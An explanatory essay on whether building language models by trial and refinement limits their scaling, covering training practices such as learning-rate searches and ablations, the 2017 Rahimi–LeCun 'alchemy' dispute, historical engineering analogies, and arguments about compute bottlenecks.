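# Does building AI by trial and refinement limit how far it can scale?

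## What does building AI by trial and refinement involve?

A large language model is a program that predicts text. Its predictions depend on billions of numbers, called parameters, which engineers set through training rather than by hand. During training, a computer runs huge amounts of text through the model and adjusts the parameters slightly after each batch, so that the predictions slowly improve.

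Engineers choose the training text, the model's internal structure, the size of each adjustment to the model during training, and much else. For most of these choices, no theory gives the right answer in advance, so developers make a change, train a model, look at the result, and keep or drop the change. Deep learning, the training of many-layered networks, is the technique behind all of today's language models. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) takes about as optimistic a view of theory as any in the field, but it concedes that people found deep learning's methods largely by trial and error and that theory plays little role in daily practice.

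AI models have improved mostly through scaling, which means using more parameters, data and computing power. People disagree about whether a field that works by trial and refinement can keep scaling. Some of the confusion comes from using the same few words for different things, so it helps to look first at what developers do.

### Choosing a learning rate

Take one small decision. In its simplest form, each step of training changes the parameters $\theta$ by the rule

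$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta \, \nabla L(\theta_t).$$

Here $L$ is the loss, the number that training is meant to reduce. For a language model, it measures how badly the model predicts text. The gradient $\nabla L$ points in the direction in which the loss rises fastest, hence the minus sign. The learning rate $\eta$ sets how far each step goes. It is a hyperparameter, a setting chosen by the developer rather than learned in training.

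The formula doesn't specify the learning rate $\eta$, so developers usually find it by trying several values. Hugging Face's *The Smol Training Playbook* (2025), an account of how the company built a small open model called SmolLM3, gives an example. The team trained a model with 1 billion parameters four times, each time on 45 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), with learning rates of 0.0001, 0.0005, 0.005 and 0.05. At 0.05 the loss rose sharply almost at once and never came back down. At 0.0001 training was stable but slow. The two middle values did about equally well.

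Each of those four attempts was a training run, one complete execution of the training process. The rest of the recipe (data, architecture, code, schedule, other hyperparameters) stayed the same, so nearly any difference between the runs came from the learning rate. A run also depends on a random seed, the number that fixes its random choices, such as the starting parameters and the order of the data. If changing the seed moved the loss as much as changing the learning rate did, the comparison couldn't show which learning rate was better.

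For SmolLM3 itself, which has 3 billion parameters, the team ran shorter tests on 100 billion tokens. The model learned much faster at a learning rate of 0.0002 than at 0.0001, and 0.0003 was slightly better still. The team chose 0.0002 because they feared that the higher rate would destabilize the real run, which would be about a hundred times longer than the tests. This was a judgement about risk that no experiment had settled.

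Even a handful of full-size tests costs too much for very large models. Developers instead use scaling laws, which are formulas fitted to smaller runs that relate loss or performance to model size, data or compute. They fit similar formulas for training settings such as the learning rate. The K2 Team's *K2-Horizon* (2026), which describes a family of six open models from a university institute in Abu Dhabi, reports that the best learning rate in small runs fell roughly with the square root of model size, so a model four times as large needs about half the rate. The team used this rule to guide its choices for larger models, up to a flagship with 375 billion parameters.

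### From recipe to finished model

Developers usually start from an existing design, which draws on years of other people's experiments. The Chinese company Moonshot started from DeepSeek-V3's design when it built Kimi K2, and three of the K2-Horizon models take their basic dimensions from Alibaba's Qwen3.

Developers then run small-scale experiments, using a smaller model or less data. Many are ablations, which remove or change one part of the recipe to see what it contributes. Hugging Face ran most of its architecture tests on the 1-billion-parameter model, and each took about a day and a half on a single machine with eight chips. When a change helped, the team added it to the recipe and started the next test from the updated version. The team judged results by benchmarks (sets of test questions) as well as by the loss, because the loss can be misleading. A model trained on Wikipedia gets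 a lower loss than one trained on ordinary web pages simply because encyclopedia prose is easier to predict.

The results are often counterintuitive. Training on scientific papers can make small models worse, even though the papers look like ideal training text. A published study had recommended that computer code make up a quarter of the training text, to improve other skills as well as coding. When the SmolLM3 team tried this, scores on English benchmarks dropped, so they cut the share to 10%. The team ran over 100 ablations, and experiments and debugging together took 161,280 GPU-hours (one GPU-hour is one specialised chip working for an hour), compared with 276,480 for the main run.

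The developer then launches the full-scale run, at the largest size it intends to use. The first and usually longest stage is pretraining, in which the model learns to predict text. In *Baking a Model*, the programmer Kent Beck (2026) compares pretraining to leaving dough in the fridge overnight. In both cases, a mistake in the preparation shows up late. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) puts the cost of building a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars, so few developers can afford to repeat the run to check whether they get the same result.

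Developers have to manage a pretraining run while it is under way. They save checkpoints, which are copies of the partly trained model from which they can restart. For the 375-billion-parameter model in *K2-Horizon*, the team saved one about every 250 steps. A monitoring program checked the recent losses every half hour. If it found a serious loss spike (a sudden rise that may be temporary), it restarted the run from a checkpoint saved before the spike. The run went back further than the latest checkpoint 40 times during pretraining.

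Some faults never show up in the loss. SmolLM3 had trained smoothly on about a trillion tokens when the team saw from benchmark scores that it was doing worse than its smaller predecessor had at the same point. The model was too big for one chip, so the software split it across two, and a bug had given both halves the same random seed. Their starting parameters were therefore correlated when they should have been independent. The team writes that they found the cause within a day because their ablations had already ruled out nearly everything else. They fixed the bug and restarted training from scratch.

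A pretrained model can continue a text but makes a poor assistant. Post-training covers the later stages that shape how the model behaves. Fine-tuning trains it further on chosen examples, such as good answers to questions. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model produces attempts, a person or a program scores them, and training adjusts the model towards those that scored well. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, developers typically alternate between such techniques and tests until the model meets their specifications. This loop is quick, with some of Hugging Face's first fine-tuning experiments taking 30 to 90 minutes. It is also informal. Somebody found one bug by asking the model to talk like a pirate, which it failed to do. The data-processing code had deleted every instruction of that kind from the training examples, but the benchmark scores had looked fine.

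The larger project in *K2-Horizon* worked much the same way. The team used reinforcement learning to train five specialist versions of the flagship, for areas such as search, tool use and scientific reasoning. It then merged them into one model, tested the result for gaps, and fine-tuned it to close them. The same mathematics recipe failed on the smallest model, whose outputs lost their variety, so the team alternated between mathematics and coding instead.

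### What "artisanal" can mean

People who dislike this way of working call it artisanal, a craft, or alchemy. "Alchemy" is the researcher Ali Rahimi's word, which *Making AI Intelligible* (2024) adopts and defends. Critics use these words to make at least four different complaints.

Developers sometimes choose by intuition, which may be what someone means by trial and refinement. One of the Hugging Face writers suspects that nearly everybody uses the same optimizer, the algorithm that turns gradients into updates, because "people are lazy," though a more charitable explanation is that it works and testing a replacement is expensive. But a team that runs a hundred ablations is not relying on intuition alone, and the same guide includes the rule "Systematic beats intuitive." Most real decisions fall somewhere between intuition and systematic testing. To choose how much text the flagship should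 process per step, the *K2-Horizon* team compared two batch sizes on three models at most an eighth as wide. The smaller batch gave a lower training loss on all three. On held-out text, it helped two of them, by 1.1% and 0.4%, and very slightly hurt the third. The team halved the batch it had planned for the flagship, betting that the small-model results would carry over.

A second complaint concerns tacit knowledge, skill that practitioners have but have not put in a form others can follow. *TACIT* (2026) quotes the philosopher Michael Polanyi's description of it, "we can know more than we can tell." Training teams surely have some of this. Hugging Face calls the work a learning-by-doing discipline and expects a team that trains a model every quarter to improve much faster than one that does so yearly. Tacit knowledge is easy to confuse with secrecy. Outsiders know little about how companies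 make the most advanced models, but a company may have a complete written recipe that it doesn't share. The K2 team released its data, code, logs and 380 checkpoints. A newcomer could use all of that to rerun the recipe and still not know how far to rewind training when a spike keeps coming back.

Others mean that the same recipe gives a different model next time, or that another group cannot reproduce the published result. Simon and colleagues point out that deep learning researchers can record every parameter and every gradient, which in principle makes their experiments unusually easy to replicate. This does not show that anyone actually replicates them at the sizes that matter.

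Some critics who say AI is built by trial and refinement mean that the field lacks an explanatory theory. Developers can report that training diverged at a learning rate of 0.05 and worked at 0.0005, but they can't derive those numbers for the model they are training. Simon and colleagues say that theorists now understand mathematically what the learning rate does in the simplest kind of training, which uses the whole dataset at every step. Theorists do not yet fully understand what it does in the optimizers that developers use on large models.

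A method can have one of these faults without the others. The four-value test above was systematic, and anyone can repeat it from the write-up, but it wasn't based on a theory. Engineers built working steam engines before thermodynamics existed, and a violin maker may produce good instruments for forty years without being able to explain what makes them good. Conversely, meteorologists know the equations of the atmosphere very well, yet two forecasts that start from almost the same weather still diverge within weeks.

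### Three claims and a gap

People debating this question tend to conflate three claims: that the field does not understand its methods, that its results do not reproduce, and that progress from scaling will therefore stall.

A method that nobody understands can still give consistent results, so claims that a field lacks understanding and that it lacks reproducibility need separate evidence. The two are easy to confuse. *Fundamental Components of Deep Learning* (2024) places the field in an "alchemy stage" because it lacks an overarching theory, then goes straight on to discuss brittle software and models whose performance drops when the seed changes. Both observations may well be right.

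A lack of theory and unreliable results are present problems, and concluding from them that scaling will stall takes much more argument. That forecast depends on how the amount of trial and error grows as models grow, and on whether small experiments keep predicting the results of large runs. Neither follows from the fact that researchers can't explain their methods. They couldn't explain them during the past decade either, yet larger training runs kept producing better models.

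Despite that record, the worry still has some basis. *Scaling is Subtler than it Seems* (2026) argues that scaling takes not only more chips and data but also a training procedure that stays stable and keeps reducing the loss, with careful scheduling of the learning rate, batch size and other settings. Many optimizers do not meet these requirements. People learned much of this by experiment. If they can apply what they learned at one model size to the next with small corrections, dependence on trial and error is a nuisance. If they have to rediscover much of it at every new size, with each trial costing more than the last, the forecast starts to look reasonable.

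### What would count as a limit

"Limit" can also mean three different things. In the strongest sense, it is a hard ceiling, a level of capability that developers who work by trial and refinement cannot pass however much they spend. In a weaker sense, it is a slower rate of progress. Models keep improving without end, but by less each year than they would if developers had a good theory to work from. In the weakest sense, each improvement takes more computing power, staff and failed runs than it would with such a theory, but a developer with enough money can still achieve it on time.

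SmolLM3 illustrates the weakest sense of "limit", in which trial and refinement raises the cost of development. Experiments and debugging added 58% to the computing cost of the main run. A theory that predicted the right data mixture and learning rate would have saved some of that, though it would not have caught the bug with the seeds. The figure is solid evidence of added cost, but it doesn't show whether there is a ceiling. It is relevant to the rate of progress only if the team could not replace the chips or months that went into testing. A developer on a fixed budget usually can't, so the higher cost also slows progress.

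## Who says machine learning is too much of a craft, and who disagrees?

In December 2017, Google researcher Ali Rahimi and Benjamin Recht received an award at NIPS, a leading machine learning conference, for a paper they had written ten years earlier. In his acceptance speech, Rahimi said that "machine learning has become alchemy," as Synced's *LeCun vs Rahimi* (2017) reported. According to Windows on Theory's *Looking for car keys under the streetlight* (2018), his point was that researchers increasingly rely on tricks that work well but they understand very poorly. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks who was then at Facebook, published a reply calling the charge insulting and wrong.

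People have argued in these terms ever since, but few critics claim that building AI by trial and refinement must limit how far it can scale. Most complain about cost, unreliability or slow progress, and the best-known arguments for a limit are not about how developers work.

### The 2017 exchange

LeCun, in *My take on Ali Rahimi's "Test of Time" award talk at NIPS*, took the speech as a complaint about missing theory. He replied that engineers have almost always built things first and explained them later. The telescope came before optics, the steam engine before thermodynamics, and the aeroplane before aerodynamics. He said this happens because theorists prefer simple phenomena and won't take on a complicated one until it matters in practice.

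LeCun thought the criticism was dangerous as well as wrong. He argued that the field had once abandoned neural networks for over ten years because nobody could prove that their training would converge, despite ample evidence that they worked. Researchers moved to methods that came with proofs, which LeCun compared to looking for lost car keys under a street light when you know you dropped them somewhere else. He thought anyone unhappy with the state of theory should work on it.

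In *An Addendum to Alchemy* (2017), Rahimi and Recht explain that by rigour they chiefly mean better experiments, rather than more theory. Rahimi was blunter in *Response to Yann LeCun*: "Math for math's sake won't help." The two thought too many researchers had come to treat "trying things until they work" as the whole of empirical science. They wanted controlled experiments, like those a physicist runs, designed to explain why something happens. By "alchemy" they meant a method that gets practical results, and they asked for "more effort in justification, not less invention."

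So LeCun was defending the use of methods that nobody fully understands, but Rahimi had not attacked their use. Rahimi was asking for simple experiments and clear teaching, which LeCun did not oppose. The researcher Ferenc Huszár wrote in *Alchemy, Rigour and Engineering* (2017) that LeCun was rebutting points Rahimi hadn't made.

Researchers disagreed about where the effort should go. In a 2018 interview quoted by MindBlog (2018), LeCun worried that a big shift from new techniques towards understanding would slow innovation, and added that "Engineering is messy." In the same article, Csaba Szepesvári of DeepMind complains that a paper is more likely to get published for beating a benchmark than for explaining how the software works. Both are claims about the rate of progress. In *Has Artificial Intelligence Become Alchemy?*, Hutson also distinguishes the alchemy complaint from the field's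 trouble with reproducing results.

In one of the addendum's technical examples, a training run broke after somebody changed how the software rounded numbers. The new rounding had changed a setting in Adam, a popular optimizer, from 0.999 to 1, and Adam divides by a quantity that becomes zero when that setting equals 1. Rahimi and Recht conceded that this was an ordinary software bug. But they stood by two other examples, in which just changing the order in which the computer added up numbers sent training towards a very different solution.

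They also argued that developers adjust a model's design until the usual optimizers can train it. A better optimizer, one that reduces the training error faster, may then produce a model that does worse on new data, because developers chose the design to suit the old optimizer. If this is common, trial and refinement produces systems whose parts developers can't replace one at a time. That could matter a great deal for scaling, since a team that changes one part for a larger model might have to search for all the other settings again.

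Rahimi wrote that LeCun had probably become so good at building deep models by running more experiments than almost anyone. Newcomers saw only entire working models, with no small building blocks to learn from. A field that passes on its skill this way can grow only as fast as people can learn it through practice. Rahimi wanted the skilled few to publish small, clear lessons. Hugging Face's playbook comes close to that, with its ablations and its honest account of the seed bug.

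### Complaints about engineering

Two years before the speech, a group at Google made a more practical complaint. Sculley, Holt and colleagues (2015) wrote in *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* that, in their experience, machine learning systems are quick and cheap to build but hard and expensive to maintain once in use. Technical debt is a programmers' term for the future work created by shortcuts taken now.

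The underlying cause is what Sculley and colleagues call the CACE principle, "Changing Anything Changes Everything." In ordinary software, engineers isolate components so that they can repair one without affecting the others. A trained model mixes all its inputs, so if one changes, the model may use every other input differently after retraining. The principle also covers hyperparameters, data selection and "essentially every other possible tweak."

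Taken literally, this would make systematic experiment hopeless. Suppose a recipe involves 20 yes-or-no choices. Testing each change on its own takes 21 runs, including one with no changes. If every choice altered the effect of every other, the only safe approach would be to test all $2^{20}$ combinations, a little over a million. Real teams do something in between, such as Hugging Face's step-by-step ablations. These work if most interactions are mild, and SmolLM3 came out well enough to suggest that they usually were, at least for that model.

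The closest thing to a limit in the Google paper is an "improvement deadlock." A team that has a model for one problem and needs to solve a slightly different one trains a second model to correct the first, then a third to correct the second. Eventually, improving any single model makes the whole system worse, because the later models have learned to compensate for its old errors. The paper suggests either teaching the corrections to the original model or accepting the extra work of building a separate one. The deadlock comes from chaining models this way, and a team with enough time can undo it.

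The paper's lessons come from experience with prediction systems in live use, and it contains few measurements. It warns, without data, that results from small-scale prototypes "rarely reflect the reality at full scale." If that held for language models, developers would have no way to plan a large training run, but later work on scaling laws points the other way.

In *Deep Learning: A Critical Appraisal*, the psychologist Gary Marcus (2018) makes ten criticisms of the field. One of them, which draws on the Google team's earlier work, is that deep learning is hard to engineer with. Marcus argues that it is fairly easy to make a system that works in some limited circumstances, but quite difficult to guarantee that it will work in others. Marcus borrows a comparison with aircraft design from the researcher Léon Bottou. Aircraft designers build complex machines from simpler parts whose performance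 they can guarantee, while machine learning offers no comparable guarantees. This is a good reason to be careful about putting a model in charge of something important, but it doesn't imply that the next model will be no better than the last.

Marcus thought deep learning would fall short of general intelligence, but for a different reason. In experiments from 1997, Marcus trained small networks to copy numbers, using only even numbers as examples. The networks then failed on every odd number, giving 14 for 15, for instance. Adding more units or layers didn't help. Marcus took this as a sign that networks can't generalise beyond the range of their training data, and argued that deep learning had little to offer on common-sense questions such as whether you can make a salad out of a polyester shirt. Language models now answer such questions easily. Marcus's argument about generalisation concerns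 what a network can learn, so it would apply just as well to networks designed from a perfect theory.

In one passage, Marcus comes close to an argument about method. He fears that the field could get stuck in a "local minimum," where every small step looks like a step backwards, by exploring one accessible class of models in ever more detail. Trial and refinement carries this risk because it rewards changes that help straight away. But that would happen only if everybody refined the same thing, and a field with many groups and a lot of money can fund some people who work on something else.

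The statistician Michael I. Jordan made the safety version of the complaint in a 2018 essay, *Artificial Intelligence — The Revolution Hasn't Happened Yet*. In a passage reproduced by Equitable Growth, Jordan writes that people put up buildings and bridges before there was civil engineering, and some of them fell down in unforeseen ways and with tragic consequences. Jordan expects the same of large systems that make decisions about people, because their builders still combine the building blocks ad hoc. The warning is about harm from the whole arrangement of data, machines and humans. It doesn't establish a limit on scale, since builders can keep putting up larger bridges for a long time even if some of them collapse.

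People looking for limits to AI made little use of the criticism that machine learning is too much of a craft. In 2019, AI Impacts compiled published arguments in *Evidence against current methods leading to human level artificial intelligence*. The list cites Marcus's 2018 paper for six of its eleven entries, including the need for huge amounts of data and the difficulty of learning causes, but never for the paper's section on engineering. It also cites Jordan, but for the lack of progress on old problems. No entry concerns craft or trial and error. The compilers included arguments that they found plausible or believed other researchers took seriously, so hardly anyone can have been arguing that AI would stall for this reason. However, they started from criticisms they already knew and may have missed some.

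### Where the argument stood in 2026

LeCun still objects to calling machine learning alchemy. After the word came back into fashion, he mocked people who use it to dismiss "bona fide engineering and empirical science," VentureBeat reported. Yet he is now among the best-known people arguing that today's leading method has a ceiling. LeCun and Manyika's *Learning Abstractions* (2026) introduces him as executive chairman of a new company, Advanced Machine Intelligence Labs. Brown University's *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (2026) reports that he said in April 2026 that human-like intelligence will need something other than large language models. So the most prominent defender of building before understanding does predict a limit, but he attributes it to the kind of model.

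The most careful recent treatment of the dispute is *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* (2026), by Timothy Nguyen of Google DeepMind. Nguyen distinguishes three kinds of rigour. Conceptual rigour means clear terms and assumptions. Epistemic rigour means knowing that a result is real and why it holds, and Nguyen measures it by whether researchers can reproduce, predict and explain what they find. Operational rigour means testing and monitoring a system until it performs reliably. In most engineering, operational rigour depends on epistemic rigour, but Nguyen argues that in deep learning it takes the place of understanding.

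This explains much of the 2017 quarrel. LeCun pointed to a record of operational success, while Rahimi asked for more epistemic rigour, especially in experiments. Nguyen also explains how operational success could advance faster than epistemic rigour. Developers can measure a model, adjust it to improve the measurement, and repeat within days or weeks, which doctors can't do with patients for practical and ethical reasons.

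Nguyen's history of the field is the part most relevant to scaling. The first approach to AI, symbolic AI, used explicit rules written by people. Researchers could trace every step these systems took, but the systems were brittle and didn't scale. The second, classical statistical learning, offered mathematical guarantees about how well a model would do on new data. But making those models larger didn't reliably make them better, because complex models tended to fit accidents in the training data. The third, deep learning, is the least well explained of the three and has scaled the furthest.

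Three cases can't establish a law, and the pattern is unsurprising because simple methods are easier to analyse and also reach their limits sooner. Still, the cases count against the view that a field must understand its methods before it can scale them. They also complicate LeCun's account of the lost decade. Nguyen credits the success of deep learning largely to faster hardware and bigger datasets, so researchers who had kept working on neural networks might have had to wait for those anyway.

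Nguyen regards the present imbalance as an accident of history that may not last, and sees two weak points in it. The first is that progress by measurement depends on sound measurements, but models may have seen the test questions during training, and a small change in the choice of benchmarks can reorder the ranking of methods. The second is alignment, which means getting a system to act on the values its designers or humanity hold. Developers need to know what a system will never do, even in situations they didn't test, and they can't learn that from good scores. Nguyen therefore expects alignment to need much more understanding than raw capability does. If that is right, a developer might be able to train a larger model by trial and error but be unable to show that it was safe to release.

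Simon and colleagues wrote that the training of large models is still "more alchemy than science," but they think a theory is on its way. They call it learning mechanics, by analogy with the physics of forces and motion, and point to five kinds of evidence.

Researchers can fully solve some simplified networks on paper, and the solutions show behaviour that real networks share, such as learning the strongest patterns in the data first. They can also study theoretical networks of infinite width, which are easier to analyse than finite ones. In measurements of real training, they have found simple regularities such as scaling laws. They have also begun to work out what individual hyperparameters do, which has led to hyperparameter transfer, a way of choosing settings on small models that stay near the best for large ones. Finally, different systems often end up alike. For instance, several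 image generators with different designs produce almost identical pictures from the same random starting noise.

One of these regularities shows what the theory looks like at its best. Imagine a loss with a single parameter, $L(\theta) = \tfrac{1}{2}\lambda\theta^2$, where $\lambda$ measures how sharply the curve bends. The gradient is $\lambda\theta$, so the training rule from the start of this subject gives

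$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta\lambda\theta_t = (1 - \eta\lambda)\,\theta_t.$$

The parameter shrinks towards the minimum at zero if $\lambda$ is below $2/\eta$, but if $\lambda$ is above $2/\eta$, each step overshoots by more than the last and training diverges. A real network has many parameters, and its loss curves by different amounts in different directions, so one would expect training to become unstable once the sharpness, the largest of these curvatures, passes $2/\eta$. In experiments with the simplest kind of training, the sharpness climbs to about that value and then hovers there. Theorists can explain why it stays there, which is that the oscillations push the network towards flatter regions, but they cannot yet explain why it climbs in realistic networks.

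This is proper science, in that the prediction matches the measurement, but it doesn't cover the kind of training that large language models need. The tools that do help developers of large models are less complete. Researchers don't know why the loss follows a scaling law or how to calculate its exponent in advance, and Simon and colleagues admit that the theory behind hyperparameter transfer doesn't fully explain how well it works. They expect their main open problems to be solved within the next decade. Until then, developers will have to keep experimenting, with theory helping at a few points.

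Quan Cheng (2026), in *Why the Valuable Capabilities of LLMs Are Precisely the Unexplainable Ones*, argues by contradiction that the theory may never catch up. Fully explaining a language model would mean writing down readable rules for everything it does. Those rules would amount to an expert system, the kind of program that AI researchers built in the 1980s by interviewing specialists and coding their answers. But expert systems are much weaker than language models, so Cheng concludes that the rules can't cover everything the model does, and that whatever they leave out is what makes the model valuable.

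The proof fails at the comparison with expert systems. A list of rules that captured everything a language model does would be as capable as the model. The failures of the 1980s show only that specialists could not write such a list by hand. Cheng also expects too much of an explanation. The gas law $PV = nRT$ relates the pressure, volume and temperature of a gas without describing individual molecules, and Simon and colleagues are looking for laws of that kind. Cheng is not pessimistic about scaling, however. If practice can permanently outpace theory, then waiting for theory is pointless and progress comes from craft.

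### What the historical comparisons support

Both sides rely heavily on history, and LeCun's list of inventions is weaker evidence than it looks. Radio came before information theory but after Maxwell's theory of electromagnetism, which had predicted radio waves. Alan Turing described a universal computer mathematically in 1936, before anyone had built an electronic one. The list also leaves out crafts that stalled for lack of an explanation, because few people remember them. It does show that a useful machine can come before a full theory of it, but the examples differ on how much further people can improve the machine without one.

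Alchemy is the one clear case of a hard ceiling. Alchemists made real discoveries, but no amount of refinement would have let them turn lead into gold, because no chemical process can do it. AI Impacts quotes the roboticist Rodney Brooks as saying that chemistry took millennia to develop despite the financial incentive. Without a theory, alchemists could not tell an impossible goal from a difficult one, and they had no measure of how close they were. AI developers do have a measure, since the loss falls and test scores rise from one model to the next, so alchemy is a poor guide to AI's next few steps. The comparison fits better where a goal is hard to measure. Windows on Theory compares alchemy with the making of secret codes before modern cryptography, when a designer could test a cipher for years without finding the flaw that an enemy would.

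Steam engines went a long way on craft. Thomas Newcomen built a working one in 1712, and engineers improved the design for more than a century before Sadi Carnot worked out its theoretical limit in 1824. In modern form, the largest share of heat that any such engine can turn into work is

$$1 - \frac{T_{\text{cold}}}{T_{\text{hot}}},$$

with temperatures counted from absolute zero. With steam at 100 °C and a condenser at 20 °C, that is about 21%. The ceiling applied to James Watt's engines although Watt had never heard of it, and it would have applied just the same if he had. Knowing the formula helps an engineer see what to change, since steam at 200 °C raises the limit to about 38%. If language models have a ceiling of this kind, a theory might locate it sooner, but developers who lack the theory didn't create it.

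Watt was also a more careful experimenter than the comparison suggests. In the 1760s, while repairing a small working model of a Newcomen engine, he found that it used far too much steam for its size. The model misrepresented the full-sized engine because a small cylinder has more surface for its volume than a large one, so it loses heat faster. Watt measured the waste, traced most of it to the repeated heating and cooling of the cylinder, and added a separate condenser. His method was much closer to what Rahimi was asking for than to "trying things until they work."

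Aircraft support LeCun's case less well. The Wright brothers flew before anyone had a satisfactory theory of wings, after testing scores of miniature ones in a home-made wind tunnel. But the designers of jet airliners such as the Boeing 747 had aerodynamics to work with, and Simon and colleagues count better aircraft among the benefits of that theory. Cheng quotes a remark by Anthropic's interpretability team that AI researchers understand AI about as well as the Wright brothers understood flight, but are already flying 747s. If that's right, AI has gone further without a theory than aviation ever did, and we can learn little from the history of aviation about what happens next.

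Flight and plumbing do suggest how much theory a craft needs in order to grow, and it may be rather little. Engineers still can't solve the equations of turbulent flow in general. What they have is the Reynolds number, which Simon and colleagues use as a model for the study of hyperparameters:

$$\mathrm{Re} = \frac{\rho v D}{\mu}.$$

The Reynolds number for flow in a pipe is $\rho v D/\mu$, where $\rho$ is the density of the fluid, $v$ its speed, $D$ the pipe's diameter and $\mu$ the fluid's viscosity. Below a certain value the flow is smooth, and well above it the flow is turbulent. A pipe twice as wide carries the same kind of flow if the fluid moves at half the speed. An engineer can therefore experiment on a small pipe and apply the result to a large one without explaining turbulence. Hyperparameter transfer is an attempt at a similar rule.

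Bridges show what can happen when builders have no such rule. Doubling every dimension of a beam makes it eight times as heavy but makes the cross-section that carries the load only four times as large, so the stress from its own weight doubles. A builder who keeps copying proportions that have always worked will eventually build a beam that breaks, even though the smaller ones showed no sign of trouble. Theory does not fully protect builders either. The engineers of the Tacoma Narrows Bridge calculated the loads on its unusually slender deck but neglected how the deck would move in the wind, and the bridge shook itself apart in 1940, four months after opening. Stone arches are safer to enlarge because whether they stand depends mostly on their shape, so medieval masons could scale them up by rules of proportion. Developers have to measure models of different sizes to find out whether a training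 recipe behaves more like the beam or the arch as it is scaled up.

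## How could dependence on trial and error limit scaling?

Measuring models of several sizes costs money, and the largest size costs the most. A serious argument for a limit starts from that expense. An imagined sceptic in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) puts it like this: "You need to actually run the experiments to know what works." The sceptic doubts that AI systems doing AI research could speed up progress without extra chips, but the same reasoning applies when people do the research. Spelled out, it has five steps:

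1. Models improve because developers try changes and keep the ones that work.
2. As models grow, each full-scale trial costs more and takes longer.
3. Developers therefore make fewer full-scale trials.
4. Small-scale experiments cannot fully replace them.
5. So each unit of spending buys less improvement than before.

All five are empirical claims, including the two with "therefore" and "so", because neither follows by logic alone from the lines above it.

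### What would refute each step

Developers improve models by trying things, but they can also get better results with hardly any new trials by running last year's recipe with more data and a larger model. If a developer did this and got most of the improvement that rivals got by experimenting, trials would matter much less than the argument assumes. They would also matter much less if a theory supplied the right settings in advance.

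Full-scale trials have become more expensive. Epoch AI's *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training* estimates that the computing power used to train leading models grew four- to fivefold every year from 2010 to 2024, far faster than chips improved. Trials have also become slower. Epoch AI found that training time across 38 large language models has grown by a factor of about 1.4 a year since 2020. Developers chose this growth, though, and could reverse it by using efficiency gains to make runs cheaper instead of larger.

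Trials don't necessarily become less frequent as they become more expensive. The number of full-scale runs a developer can do in a year is its yearly computing power divided by the computing power each run uses, so it falls only if the computing power per run grows faster than the developer's total. According to Forethought, the largest runs grew much faster over the past decade than the world's supply of AI computing power. A company whose stock of chips grew as fast as its runs could still do as many each year.

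Most of the disagreement is about whether small experiments can substitute for large ones. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, traced 36 pretraining techniques in two families of open models back to the papers that introduced them, and estimated the computing power used in each paper's experiments. About half took no more than OpenAI had used to train GPT-2, its 2019 model, and a quarter took almost none. Among those that took a significant amount, requirements grew about 2.5-fold a year, more slowly than those of the largest training runs. If both trends are right, the typical experiment shrank as a share of a full-scale run, yet its results still ended up in leading models. But Barnett counts only published successes, which leaves out failed experiments and much of developers' later work checking the techniques at scale.

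*How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (Josephson, 2025) separates advances that help at any size from those that help only in large models. Three advances of the first kind together let a model of 165 million parameters reach the same loss with about 3.5 times less computing power. Josephson estimates that the largest scale-dependent advances brought gains of 10 to 50 times, and that such advances account for perhaps 99% of the total historical gain.

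Almost all of that comes from one invention, the transformer (the design behind today's language models), and its descendants. Barnett notes that the transformer's inventors trained all their models on a single machine with eight chips. They could see that it worked, but not how much it would help on thousands of chips. The argument holds only if developers can't tell from small experiments whether a change will help at full scale, let alone how much. Developers would refute it by repeatedly and correctly predicting which changes will help at that scale.

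Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) write in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that it is unclear whether experiments must grow along with the largest training runs. The paper's 22 authors include Geoffrey Hinton and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki.

Falling returns are the hardest part to test. Under the usual scaling laws, each unit of spending buys less improvement as models grow, whatever method developers use. Blaming trial and error requires showing that returns fall faster than that. Forethought offers a different test. Near-full-scale experiments became rarer over the past decade, yet progress in algorithms didn't slow. This is good evidence against a hard bottleneck but weaker evidence about returns, because companies spent far more on research over the same period and so got less progress per dollar. Josephson adds that a leading company's "small"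 experiments may now use hundreds of chips, which might be enough to reveal most of what matters.

### Ten large runs or a thousand small ones

Three simple calculations show how much depends on the details. Their numbers are illustrations, not measurements.

Suppose one full-scale run takes a tenth of the computing power that a developer has in a year. The developer could do at most ten such runs that year, and ten would use all of its computing power. Skipping one would free enough for a thousand experiments that each use a thousandth as much, or nearly three a day.

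At three AI companies, final training runs took on the order of a tenth of spending on computing for research and development. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on this computing in 2024, and that 9.6% of it went to the final training runs of released models. The share was 12.3% at the Chinese company Z.ai and 22.6% at its competitor MiniMax. The rest went to experiments, making training data, and models that the companies never released. These shares cover all of a company's final runs, so a single run takes less.

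Whether that is money well spent depends on how much a small experiment reveals. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, write the number of near-full-scale experiments that a company can run as

$$E = x\,\frac{K_{\text{res}}}{K_{\text{tra}}}.$$

Here $K_{\text{res}}$ is the computing power for research, $K_{\text{tra}}$ is the computing power for training, and $x$ is the benefit of extrapolating from smaller runs. If $K_{\text{res}}$ and $K_{\text{tra}}$ are equal and small runs reveal nothing about full-size ones, $x$ is 1 and the company gets one experiment. If a run a thousandth of the size is as informative as a full-size one, $x$ is 1,000 and the company gets a thousand experiments.

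If full-scale runs grow fourfold while the research budget only doubles, $E$ halves, unless researchers learn to get the same information from experiments half as large relative to the full run. Small experiments therefore have to keep giving that information as they become an ever smaller fraction of the full run.

Whitfill and Wu also asked whether companies can replace experiments with thinking. They looked at how four AI companies divided their resources between staff and computing power from 2014 to 2024. They found that companies could easily make this substitution when they measured raw computing power, but not when they measured near-full-scale experiments. In the second case, adding researchers without adding experiments would achieve nothing. The result therefore depends on whether research needs near-full-scale experiments, which is the point in dispute, and 27 data points are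 too few to settle it.

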